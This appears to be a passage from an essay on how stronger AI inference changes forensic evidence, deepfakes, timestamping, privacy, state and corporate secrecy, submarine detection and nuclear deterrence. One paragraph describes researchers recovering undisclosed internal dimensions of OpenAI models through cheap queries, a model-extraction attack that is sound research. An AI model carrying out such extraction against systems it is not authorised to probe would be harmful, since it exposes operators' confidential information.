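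The same DNA test can clear an innocent person and identify the guilty one. By 2018, investigators had identified the real culprit in about half of DNA exonerations, according to the Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States*. In 2019, genealogists traced the man who had murdered Angie Dodge in Idaho in 1996. That cleared Christopher Tapp, who had falsely confessed and spent twenty years in prison. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Distant Kinship Inference and Forensic Genetic Genealogy* lists this as the first reported exoneration through genetic genealogy.

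But DNA lasts unusually well, and Kothari notes that fewer than one crime in ten leaves any to test. Whether a bribe paid today is discovered in 2050 will probably depend on whether somebody kept the messages or bank records.

### A hundred innocent matches

Suppose an AI compares a trace from an old crime with the records of a million people. It always recognizes the culprit, but it also wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000. If the culprit is among the million, the AI names the culprit and about 100 innocent people. With no other evidence, each person named has about a 1% chance of being guilty.

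A prosecutor could truthfully tell a jury that only one innocent person in 10,000 would match. Jurors might conclude that the defendant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent, when the chance is actually 99%. If the search didn't include the culprit's records, everyone who matched is innocent. Running the same search for a thousand old crimes would produce about 100,000 false matches.

Independent evidence would shorten the list, as it did in the search for secret informants. Suppose the culprit's phone was near the scene, and only one innocent person in 1,000 had a phone there at the time. On average, 0.1 of the 100 innocent people would also match, so somebody who matches on both counts is about 91% likely to be guilty.

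This works only if the investigator chose the second test before looking at the results. A superhuman AI with a detailed file on everyone could try 500 such tests on each person. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an innocent person look suspicious, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

About 39 of the 100 innocent people would then have a second piece of evidence against them, so that evidence would be worth very little. A careful AI would allow for the number of tests it had tried, but a jury couldn't do so if it heard only about the one that succeeded.

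Even a correct DNA match may not show what happened. Gary Dotson was convicted of rape in Illinois in 1979. His accuser later admitted she had made up the attack, and in 1988 a DNA test showed that the sample had come from her boyfriend, as Kothari recounts. A database search would have correctly matched the sample to the boyfriend, and could have implicated him in a rape that never happened.

### How courts test a method

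In American federal courts, a judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear about it. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges have considered whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other experts have reviewed it, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the field accepts it.

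Researchers measure error rates by giving experts problems with known answers. In 2011 Bradford Ulery and colleagues tested 169 fingerprint examiners, who wrongly matched 0.1% of the pairs from different people and missed 7.5% of the true matches.

A rate like that may understate the errors in a database search, because the search picks out the innocent people who look most like the culprit. In 2004 the FBI searched its database for a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings, and its examiners matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An expert appointed by the court agreed. Spanish police then matched the print to another man. The experts who agreed on Mayfield had all looked at the same misleadingly similar print, and some knew what the others had concluded.

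Mistakes like this are common in convictions that courts later overturn. The National Registry of Exonerations found false or misleading forensic evidence in 39 of the 97 American exonerations it had recorded for 2025 (cited in Levy, 2026, *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor*). One of those exonerated was Subramanyam Vedam, who spent more than 40 years in prison after the state's expert made mistakes about the victim's bullet wounds.

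The federal courts haven't settled how to treat an AI's conclusions when no expert presents them. A proposed Rule 707, part of which appears in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, would apply the test for expert witnesses to such conclusions. According to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee decided in May 2026 not to recommend action for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version of the rule is more than three years away at the earliest.

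### Forgery and the liar's dividend

People planted evidence long before AI. Levy cites more than 200 people falsely convicted of possessing drugs or weapons planted by Ronald Watts, a Chicago police sergeant, and his fellow officers. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. The government later dropped the case, and the forgery became public only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. No one has shown that the informant used AI.

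Easy forgery also weakens genuine evidence. Suppose there is a 1 in 11 chance, or odds of 1 to 10, that an official took a bribe. If he did, a video of it has a 20% chance of turning up. If he didn't, any such video would be fake. When a convincing fake requires a film studio, the chance of one turning up might be 1 in 10,000, so a video raises the odds that he took the bribe to 200 to 1. When anyone with a grudge can make one in an afternoon, the chance might be 2%, and the same video raises the odds only to 1 to 1.

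Because deepfakes exist, a guilty official can dismiss a real video as fake, an advantage that legal writers call the "liar's dividend". *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that the council has advised judges neither to accept such a claim just because deepfakes are possible nor to dismiss it without consideration. The Iowa Supreme Court took a similar approach in *State v. Amyda*. The defendant argued that a video of a sexual assault might be a deepfake, but he had no evidence that anyone had altered it, and the victim recognized her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on his hand. The court upheld his conviction (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*).

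That is sensible while fakes are rare, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports few cases so far, but it may not remain so. The approach assumes that judges and juries can usually tell real recordings from synthetic ones, or at least notice when they can't. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarizes a paper that questions this assumption. A forger who had seen the victim's bedroom and the man's tattoo could also put both in a fake.

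A later investigator has an advantage over a forger working today, who can't know which details a future AI will be able to check. A fake video of a street, for example, has to agree with the weather, the shadows, the hum of mains electricity and other people's pictures of the same street. A fake typed note is much harder to catch because it has so few details to check against other records. And someone who forges a 2026 document in 2045 will have 2045's AI to help make it consistent.

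### Records that a later investigator can check

People can make that last kind of forgery much harder by publishing a record's hash now. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single comma in the file changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If someone publishes a file's hash today and produces the file in 2045, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the file hasn't changed.

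The hash doesn't reveal the contents of the file unless they are easy to guess. A file containing only "yes" or "no" would need a long random number added to it, because otherwise anyone could hash both words and compare the results with the file's hash.

A timestamping service can handle a million files at once. It pairs their hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it publishes. The owner of a file needs to keep only about 20 intermediate hashes to prove that the file was included. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a hash of this kind every week in the *New York Times*. To make a document look older than one of those notices, a forger would have to replace that issue of the newspaper in every library that had kept it.

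A digital signature also links a file to a person, or strictly to whoever had that person's secret key. If someone broke the mathematics behind elliptic-curve signatures, an attacker in 2040 could sign a forged letter with a minister's key and date it 2026. A genuine letter whose hash appeared in a 2026 newspaper would still be distinguishable from the forgery. Hash functions can fail too. In 2017 researchers produced two files with the same hash under an older function, SHA-1, though this didn't let them replace a file that somebody else had already made.

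Timestamps have several limits:

- They show that a file existed by a certain date, but it could be much older. Including something unpredictable, such as that day's share prices, shows that it isn't.
- A liar can timestamp a false diary every night.
- Someone can timestamp ten contradictory accounts and later reveal only the one that suits them.
- A camera that signs its pictures will also sign a picture of a screen.
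- If each entry in a log includes the hash of the one before, anyone can see that an entry has been removed. Nobody can see that an entry was never written.

### Sealing a log instead of deleting it

Companies delete many records to protect their customers, which also destroys any evidence of wrongdoing in those records. One proposal for conversations with AI systems is to encrypt the logs so that nobody can read them soon but a superintelligent AI could read them later. Its main purpose is to preserve something of the AI for the AI's own sake, but the logs could also be evidence. The proposed methods include dividing the key among organizations that agree not to combine their pieces, hiding the pieces at random places on the ocean floor, or making decryption use far more energy than humanity now produces in a decade.

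None of these guarantees an opening date. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years, and a team with special hardware was about to finish after two months. This year's sudden progress in breaking codes makes any such estimate look even less reliable.

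Dividing the key works better, at least in theory. Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split a key into five pieces so that any three can rebuild it and any two reveal nothing. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of giving up its piece too early, the chance that at least three do is 0.9%. If the chance is 30% each, it rises to 16%. But the holders aren't independent if one government can give orders to all of them.

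Between 2001 and 2006, researchers working for Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, who understood that nobody would hear the tapes while they were alive. In 2011 the American authorities demanded some of the tapes on behalf of the British police. The college eventually had to hand them over, which exposed people who had trusted that the tapes would stay sealed. In 2019 a judge in Belfast excluded one man's interviews as unreliable, and he was cleared.

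A sealed log also contains things said by and about people who never agreed to be included. Whoever has the strongest AI when the log is opened will decide what to look for, and the people in it cannot know who that will be.

### Time limits and new standards

Even certain proof of a crime may come after the legal time limit for prosecuting it. Prosecutors could charge Joseph DeAngelo, the Golden State Killer, with murder but not with the rapes he had committed in the 1970s, because California's time limit had passed. Most American federal crimes have a limit of five years, while murder generally has none. England has no general limit for serious crimes. In *Stogner v. California* (2003), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state can't reopen a prosecution once its time limit has run out, so a legislature that wants future AI to help prosecute today's crimes has to extend the limits before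 they expire. Some legislatures already make exceptions for DNA evidence. Under federal law, a new period can start when a DNA test identifies someone, and prosecutors in several states have kept the time limit from running out by charging an unnamed person identified only by a DNA profile.

One reason for these limits is that evidence decays. Better inference weakens this reason only if it helps both sides equally, and it may not. A stored email could still incriminate somebody in 2060, after the colleague who knew it was a joke has died. Existing law can also stop people from using evidence that might clear them. Kothari points out that Delaware can prosecute a murder at any time, but a person convicted there has only three years to request a DNA test. Legislators there are considering a bill to remove the three-year limit.

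Another reason is that people should eventually be able to stop worrying about what they did when they were young, and stronger AI doesn't weaken that reason.

Courts generally can't punish people for acts that were legal at the time. The US Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights both forbid it, though the Convention makes an exception for acts that were already criminal under principles recognized by civilized nations. Employers, voters and grandchildren aren't bound by such rules. They may judge a joke from 2009 by the standards of 2049, and people who wrote a lot will have left them more to judge.

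Expecting to be held to account later may change what people do now. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped sharply after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. Other things may have contributed to the drop, but visiting those pages was legal, so the people who stayed away were presumably worried about how it would look.

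The same expectation would deter some crimes, but it would also deter whistleblowers, who have to consider who might be in power when somebody identifies them. A corrupt manager and the clerk who reports him both leave traces, and if the manager's friends do the searching, the clerk may have more to fear than the manager.

### Who gains?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, is more hopeful than most people about privacy. He thinks technology has mostly increased social privacy, which people have from their families and neighbours, and reduced institutional privacy, which they have from governments and companies. In his view, institutions learn too much partly because the information they need is bundled with information they don't. A guard who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb has to open it and see everything else inside, while a sniffer dog can detect a bomb without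 revealing the other contents. Garfinkel argues that AI could similarly answer specific questions about many kinds of record without showing institutions the rest.

The records don't even have to be in one place. Three police forces that have each employed the same officer could work out how many complaints he has had in total without showing one another their figures. If the first force has had four, it splits that number into three pieces that add up to four, such as 61, −82 and 25, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. The other forces do the same with their own figures. Each force then announces the sum of the three pieces it holds, and those three sums add up to the total. Real systems use clock arithmetic so that the pieces reveal nothing. In principle, methods like this work for any calculation, including a search for phones that were near several bank robberies. They were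 too slow for most purposes when Garfinkel made his argument, and he expected AI to reduce institutional privacy in the near term.

In *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, Vaniver expects less restraint. Governments will want mass surveillance to prevent terrorism, and will then use it for other things. An AI can also infer facts that people never agreed to reveal, such as their heart rate from the colour of their face on video. Vaniver proposes monitoring those who run the surveillance, tolerating harmless oddities, and bringing the law closer to what people do. Otherwise, if nearly everyone speeds, a system that records every car lets the police fine anyone they like.

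So far the evidence favours Vaniver. The FBI built its DNA database to solve crimes, but by June 2025 US border officials had sent it samples from more than 133,000 children and teenagers, some as young as four, according to Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database*. The public might well support something closer to Garfinkel's version. In the survey by Tjader and colleagues, 88% of Americans accepted genetic genealogy for at least some criminal investigations, but people strongly preferred programmes in which the police didn't secretly collect DNA from a suspect's relatives. Police in most of the US are allowed to collect relatives' DNA this way.

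How well Garfinkel's sniffer dog protects people also depends on who trains it. A system that reports only whether someone has a bomb could just as easily report only whether they have attended a protest, and withholding everything else would not protect the people who had attended one.

### If only a few hold the strongest systems

A government with much better AI than anyone else could mislead the public without accusing anyone innocent. Suppose the ruling party and the opposition each have 1,000 officials, and 50 in each have taken bribes. An AI that can identify 90% of them would expose 45 in each party if it searched both parties' records. If the government searches only the opposition's records, the public sees 45 real scandals in the opposition and none in the ruling party. A company could do the same to its critics, or use its AI to find which of its own old records to delete.

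Giving defendants access to the same system would help, since they could look for evidence that the prosecution had missed or left out. Courts could also insist on evidence that people can check without the AI. Anyone who can read Chabot's diary can compare it with the sketchbook, whichever model found the footnote. If the prosecution has only a secret model's estimate that the defendant is 99.9% likely to be guilty, the defence can't tell whether the model ran one test or five hundred.

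## What can states and companies still keep secret?

Governments and companies try to keep three things from their rivals: where something is now, what they did in the past, and what they will decide next. Better inference threatens each differently. A submarine's position matters only until the submarine moves, so a rival has to work it out quickly, and an AI built in 2040 is no danger to today's patrol. A government running a secret weapons programme today has to hide it from every AI built later, for as long as the traces last. A decision nobody has made yet has left no traces, so a rival can only predict it from the habits, interests and preparations of the people who will make it.

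### Submarines and missile trucks

A country deters nuclear attack mainly by being able to strike back, so some of its weapons have to survive an attack. Missile silos, whose locations are known, rely on thick concrete, while missile submarines and truck-mounted launchers rely on hiding.

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology is undermining both protections. They estimate in their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, that an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo has risen from about 9% in 1985 to about 90% now. Hiding is getting harder too. American-led forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, but they now have better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, adds that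 AI is good at finding faint patterns in very noisy data, which is what this search requires.

Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking that American missile submarines were vulnerable. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

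*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why more computing power doesn't solve the problem of finding submarines. A search system decides thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine or just noise. At a million decisions an hour, a system that wrongly reports a submarine once in every 100,000 decisions produces 240 false alarms a day, in an ocean that may contain a dozen real targets. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses the quietest submarines. Above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing, because the recordings don't contain enough information about where the submarine is.

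The submarine also moves. At 5 knots, about 9 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within about 270 square kilometres an hour after someone detects it. After a day it could be anywhere within 155,000, an area larger than England. Searching for something that moves unpredictably is never certain to succeed, because it may slip into an area the searcher has already covered. In the simplest model, the chance of finding it is

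1 − e^(−*n*)

where *n* is the number of times the searcher could have swept the whole area. A 95% chance takes three sweeps' worth of searching, and a 99% chance takes more than four.

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, partly because the same sensors and drones can protect them. Russia and China keep theirs near home, where an intruding submarine has to get past the defender's sensors. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, also considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Of the technologies Sanchez examined, only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, can improve detection, and the improvement is gradual. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of sonar in most of the areas it studied, which may make submarines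 harder to detect there.

Others expect the oceans to become transparent. The engineer David Stupples thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will Science and Technology Make the Oceans Transparent?* (2020) judged it likely by the 2050s, using a model its makers call subjective. Graham and Singer report in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that China is building a network of sensors from the seabed to space. Asia Times cites Chinese articles claiming that such a system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. It also cites two British analysts who point out that this would require many connected layers of sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on what each submarine sounds like.

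In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that AI could expose secrets by helping states collect more data, rather than by analysing it better. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford thousands of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines and underwater drones to follow them.

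More satellites would help little if each one detects almost nothing, and Stefanick knows of no evidence that radar from space can reliably find deep, slow submarines. Drones that follow submarines are more plausible, but today's lack the endurance and risk revealing themselves when they communicate. AI-assisted engineering might solve both problems. Forecasts that submarines will stay hidden also depend on the defender having time to respond. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who think submarines will probably stay hidden, accepted on the 80,000 Hours podcast that very sudden progress in AI could change this.

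Mobile launchers are easier to find because satellites can see the roads they use. An attacker could train an AI on pictures of launchers from military parades, then use it to narrow the search. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) examines how AI, drones and data analysis are changing the contest between hiding launchers and finding them. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as driving at night, hanging netting over stretches of road and building dummies. Thomas MacDonald concluded in his doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, that measures like these make space-based radar unlikely to undermine mobile missiles. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) also doubted that American radar satellites could track China's launchers continuously, though he warned that the American arsenal was so large that it might destroy them anyway.

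An attacker has to find nearly everything at the same moment. If it has a 99% chance of finding each of 10 submarines and 100 launchers, its chance of finding all 110 is only 33%. A single missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

A navy can also fail to notice that its submarines' locations are no longer secret. Lieber and Press report that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War.

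### Harmless details that add up

Past actions are harder to hide because a rival can collect traces slowly from many places. Officials call this the mosaic problem, in which details that are harmless on their own reveal a secret when combined.

In November 2017 Strava, an app for recording runs and bike rides, published a world map of more than a billion of its users' activities, with no names attached. Two months later Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian student, noticed that the map showed military bases. London was a solid glow, but in the deserts of Syria and the valleys of Afghanistan almost the only people using the app were foreigners, many of them soldiers. Their laps around the inside of a fence stood out as bright loops on a dark background.

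A rough calculation shows how much a loop revealed. Suppose a desert is divided into squares, and one in 1,000 contains a foreign base. A bright loop appears in 60% of the squares with a base and in one in 10,000 of the others. A loop is then 6,000 times as likely in a square with a base, so seeing one raises the odds of a base from about 1 to 1,000 to about 6 to 1. The same loop in London would not be evidence of a base.

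Satellite pictures of many of these places were already public, but they covered the whole desert. Strava's map showed which compounds to look at, which were occupied and which roads their occupants used. Others soon found that the app's leaderboards named some of the runners. In August 2018 the Pentagon banned deployed staff from using location features on their devices.

No individual soldier had revealed anything important, and an official checking any one run would have approved it. This kind of checking fails because there are too many combinations to review. A thousand harmless documents make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. A person can review the documents but not all the combinations, though an AI can review far more of the combinations than a person can. A government could use an AI to attack its own files before releasing them, much as the Census Bureau attacked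 its own published tables. But the government can test the files only against sources it knows about, and a rival may have others or get them later.

### How long should a secret last?

The United States automatically declassifies most classified records after 25 years, unless an agency obtains an exemption for something still sensitive, such as a spy's identity. This rule makes the most sense if the record is the main way to learn the secret, which becomes less likely as AI gets better at inferring secrets from other evidence.

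A release can also reveal more than the agency intended. For example, an old intelligence report might black out the source's name but describe three meetings in a foreign ministry. If the ministry's archive lists the 12, 15 and 9 people who attended, it may show that only one person was at all three. Historians already restore some censored passages by comparing two releases of the same document in which reviewers blacked out different lines. An AI could look for such pairs in every archive at once.

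Keeping records closed for 50 years would protect a source whom only an intelligence agency's own files could expose. It wouldn't help with traces the agency doesn't control, such as a ministry's attendance lists or the stored telegrams that the Venona codebreakers read. An agency could set different periods for different secrets, depending on how much of the evidence it controls.

Covert programmes that depend on permanent secrecy are the most exposed. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed bad meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. In the early 1990s the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues visited the city, read the dates on gravestones, and asked families where the victims had lived and worked. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from a military laboratory, and animals had died in villages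 further along the same line. Weather records showed the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. President Yeltsin had by then admitted the military was responsible, but the map of victims would have been strong evidence without his admission.

After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, the KGB took the records, but investigators could still use the graves, the families' memories and that week's weather reports. A programme that leaves 200 independent traces, each with a 1% chance that somebody will find and understand it, has a 13% chance of staying secret. If better inference raises that 1% to 3%, the chance of secrecy falls to 0.2%. Officials who approve such a programme now should assume that someone will eventually discover it existed. Their unrecorded private conversations are much more likely to stay secret, just as mapping the Sverdlovsk deaths couldn't reveal who had made the mistake.

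### What a company gives away

Companies leave similar clues when they hire, build and sell things. In February 2015 the battery maker A123 Systems sued Apple for hiring away its engineers. From the lawsuit and Apple's other hires from the car industry, reporters concluded that Apple was working on a car. Apple reportedly cancelled the project nine years later without ever announcing it.

Power use and aerial pictures can show how big an operation is. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the capacity of AI data centres from building permits and from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. If a site draws 300 megawatts and each chip, with its share of the cooling, needs 1.5 kilowatts, the site has enough power for about 200,000 chips, but this doesn't show what they are computing.

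The product itself may reveal more. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues sent queries to two of OpenAI's older language models and, for less than $20, worked out the exact width of their internal layers, which the company had never published. A chemist can also learn a lot about a drink's ingredients by analysing it. But if two manufacturing processes produce exactly the same drink, analysing it won't show which one the company used. Failed recipes are safer still, because the company never sold anything made from them.

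The law protects companies against some ways of discovering their secrets. In 1969 photographers flew over an unfinished DuPont chemical plant in Texas and took pictures that could have revealed a secret process. An appeals court ruled that this was an improper way to learn a trade secret, even from public airspace, because DuPont couldn't reasonably be expected to put a roof over a building site. But American law doesn't protect information that others can readily work out by proper means, such as studying a product they have bought. If AI makes more secrets easy to work out from products and public records, companies may also lose legal protection for them.

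### Decisions nobody has made yet

An AI can often predict what people will do because they have habits. The only decisions it can't predict better than chance are those that depend on nothing it could know beforehand.

A simple inspection game shows why this matters. Each day a factory can dump waste illegally, which saves it 10 (in thousands of dollars, say). If an inspector comes that day, the factory pays a fine and ends up 30 worse off. When the chance of an inspection is *p*, its average result from dumping is

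10 × (1 − *p*) − 30 × *p*

| Chance of inspection that day | Average result of dumping |
|---|---|
| 10% | +6 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 33% | −3.3 |

The inspector has time to visit one day in three, which is enough to deter dumping if she is equally likely to come on any day. But people who try to act randomly usually avoid repeating themselves. An AI studying this inspector's past visits might find that she comes only 10% of the time on the day after a visit. The factory can then dump on those days at an average profit of 6, even though she still visits one day in three.

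If the inspector rolls a fair die each morning and visits the factory only when it shows 1 or 2, her past visits don't help predict whether she will come today. A superhuman AI with complete records of her life would still put the chance at one in three. She can even publish the rule, because the factory loses money by dumping even if it knows the odds. A submarine commander can choose a course the same way.

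How well randomness resists prediction depends on its source. A pseudorandom generator is only as safe as its key. An observer with a fast enough camera might predict how a real die will land just before it settles. Radioactive decay is safer because, under standard quantum mechanics, no one can predict when an atom will decay.

The inspector should roll the die as late as possible, because once she has rolled it, her choice starts leaving traces. She books a car and drives towards the factory. If she rolls at eight and arrives at nine, the factory's staff have an hour to find out, but if she rolls the night before, they have twelve.

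Choosing at random works when the options are about equally good, such as which day to inspect. No president would decide at random whether to invade a neighbour, and an invasion takes months to prepare. In January 2022 American officials said that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine, which an army on exercise has little reason to do. This was good evidence that Russia was getting ready to fight. It couldn't prove that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and if he hadn't, there was no decision yet for anyone to discover.

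### Decoys and false trails

People who can't hide something can add false alternatives. One real launcher among 15 identical dummies leaves an attacker with 16 possibilities, or 4 bits of uncertainty. *Military Deception* (War on the Rocks, 2019) argues that AI could help hiders at least as much as seekers. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND Corporation, 2026) advises the American military to look for ways to use AI for deception.

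Dummies are less useful against someone who compares many sources. Suppose an attacker has four sensors, measuring heat, weight, radio signals and the crew's movements, and each correctly distinguishes a real launcher from a dummy 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and all four indicate that the same vehicle is real, the chance that it is real rises from 6% to about 66%. If all four depend on heat, they amount to one sensor, and the chance is only about 13%. A good dummy therefore has to match a real launcher in every way the attacker can measure. It may be cheaper to make the real launcher look like a dummy.

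A deceiver can also try to control all the sources. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England to make the Germans expect an attack at Calais. They built dummy landing craft and sent out false radio traffic. Germany's spies in Britain confirmed the story. The British controlled all of these spies, so their reports agreed, and comparing them couldn't have exposed the trick. Regular air photographs of the empty camps might have, but German planes could seldom get through.

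Commercial satellites and widespread mobile phones have made it much harder to control everything a rival sees. But a decoy that protects a position only has to work until the real object moves. The army the Allies invented before the Normandy landings kept German divisions near Calais for weeks afterwards, which was long enough, even though historians later learned the truth. False documents meant to hide a past action have to stay consistent with every source that becomes available later, so, like forged evidence against a person, they are more likely to fail as time passes.

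### Does openness keep the peace?

If AI makes rivals more visible to each other, they may become less afraid. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Spy satellites started sending back film in August 1960, and by September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, while some earlier forecasts had been in the hundreds. According to ScienceBlog's summary of a 2018 RAND paper, better analysis by AI could likewise reduce the risk of miscalculation, although it might also make retaliatory forces more vulnerable.

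Better monitoring could also make treaties easier to verify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists this among the less risky nuclear uses of AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and a new treaty could use such monitoring.

But the satellite pictures of 1961 also showed that the Soviet Union had so few missiles that an attacker might destroy them all. That same month Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, circulated a study of how the United States could do it. President Kennedy didn't carry out the plan, but his staff could hardly have written it while they believed the Soviets had hundreds of hidden missiles.

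Lieber and Press conclude that cutting arsenals could now be dangerous because it leaves an attacker with fewer targets to find. Carr and MacDonald replied that this conclusion would need much stronger evidence than Lieber and Press had provided. The danger depends a lot on whether a rival learns only the number of weapons or also their locations. Under the START treaty of 1991, each side could ask the other to bring the mobile launchers at a chosen base into the open, where satellites could count them. The launchers could then drive away and hide again. An AI that could follow each launcher from the base would give a rival their locations as well as their number, and a country that feared this might refuse to allow the count.

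An attacker would also need to be much more certain than a defender before acting. A president considering a first strike would have to be almost sure that the AI had found every weapon, and nobody can test that without starting a war. The other side needs only to suspect that its weapons are no longer hidden. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a country in that position may feel it has to use its missiles before it loses them. Pimpale expects governments to shorten their decision times and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack, even before anyone has built the systems he describes. A false alarm could then start a war even if the submarines were still hidden.
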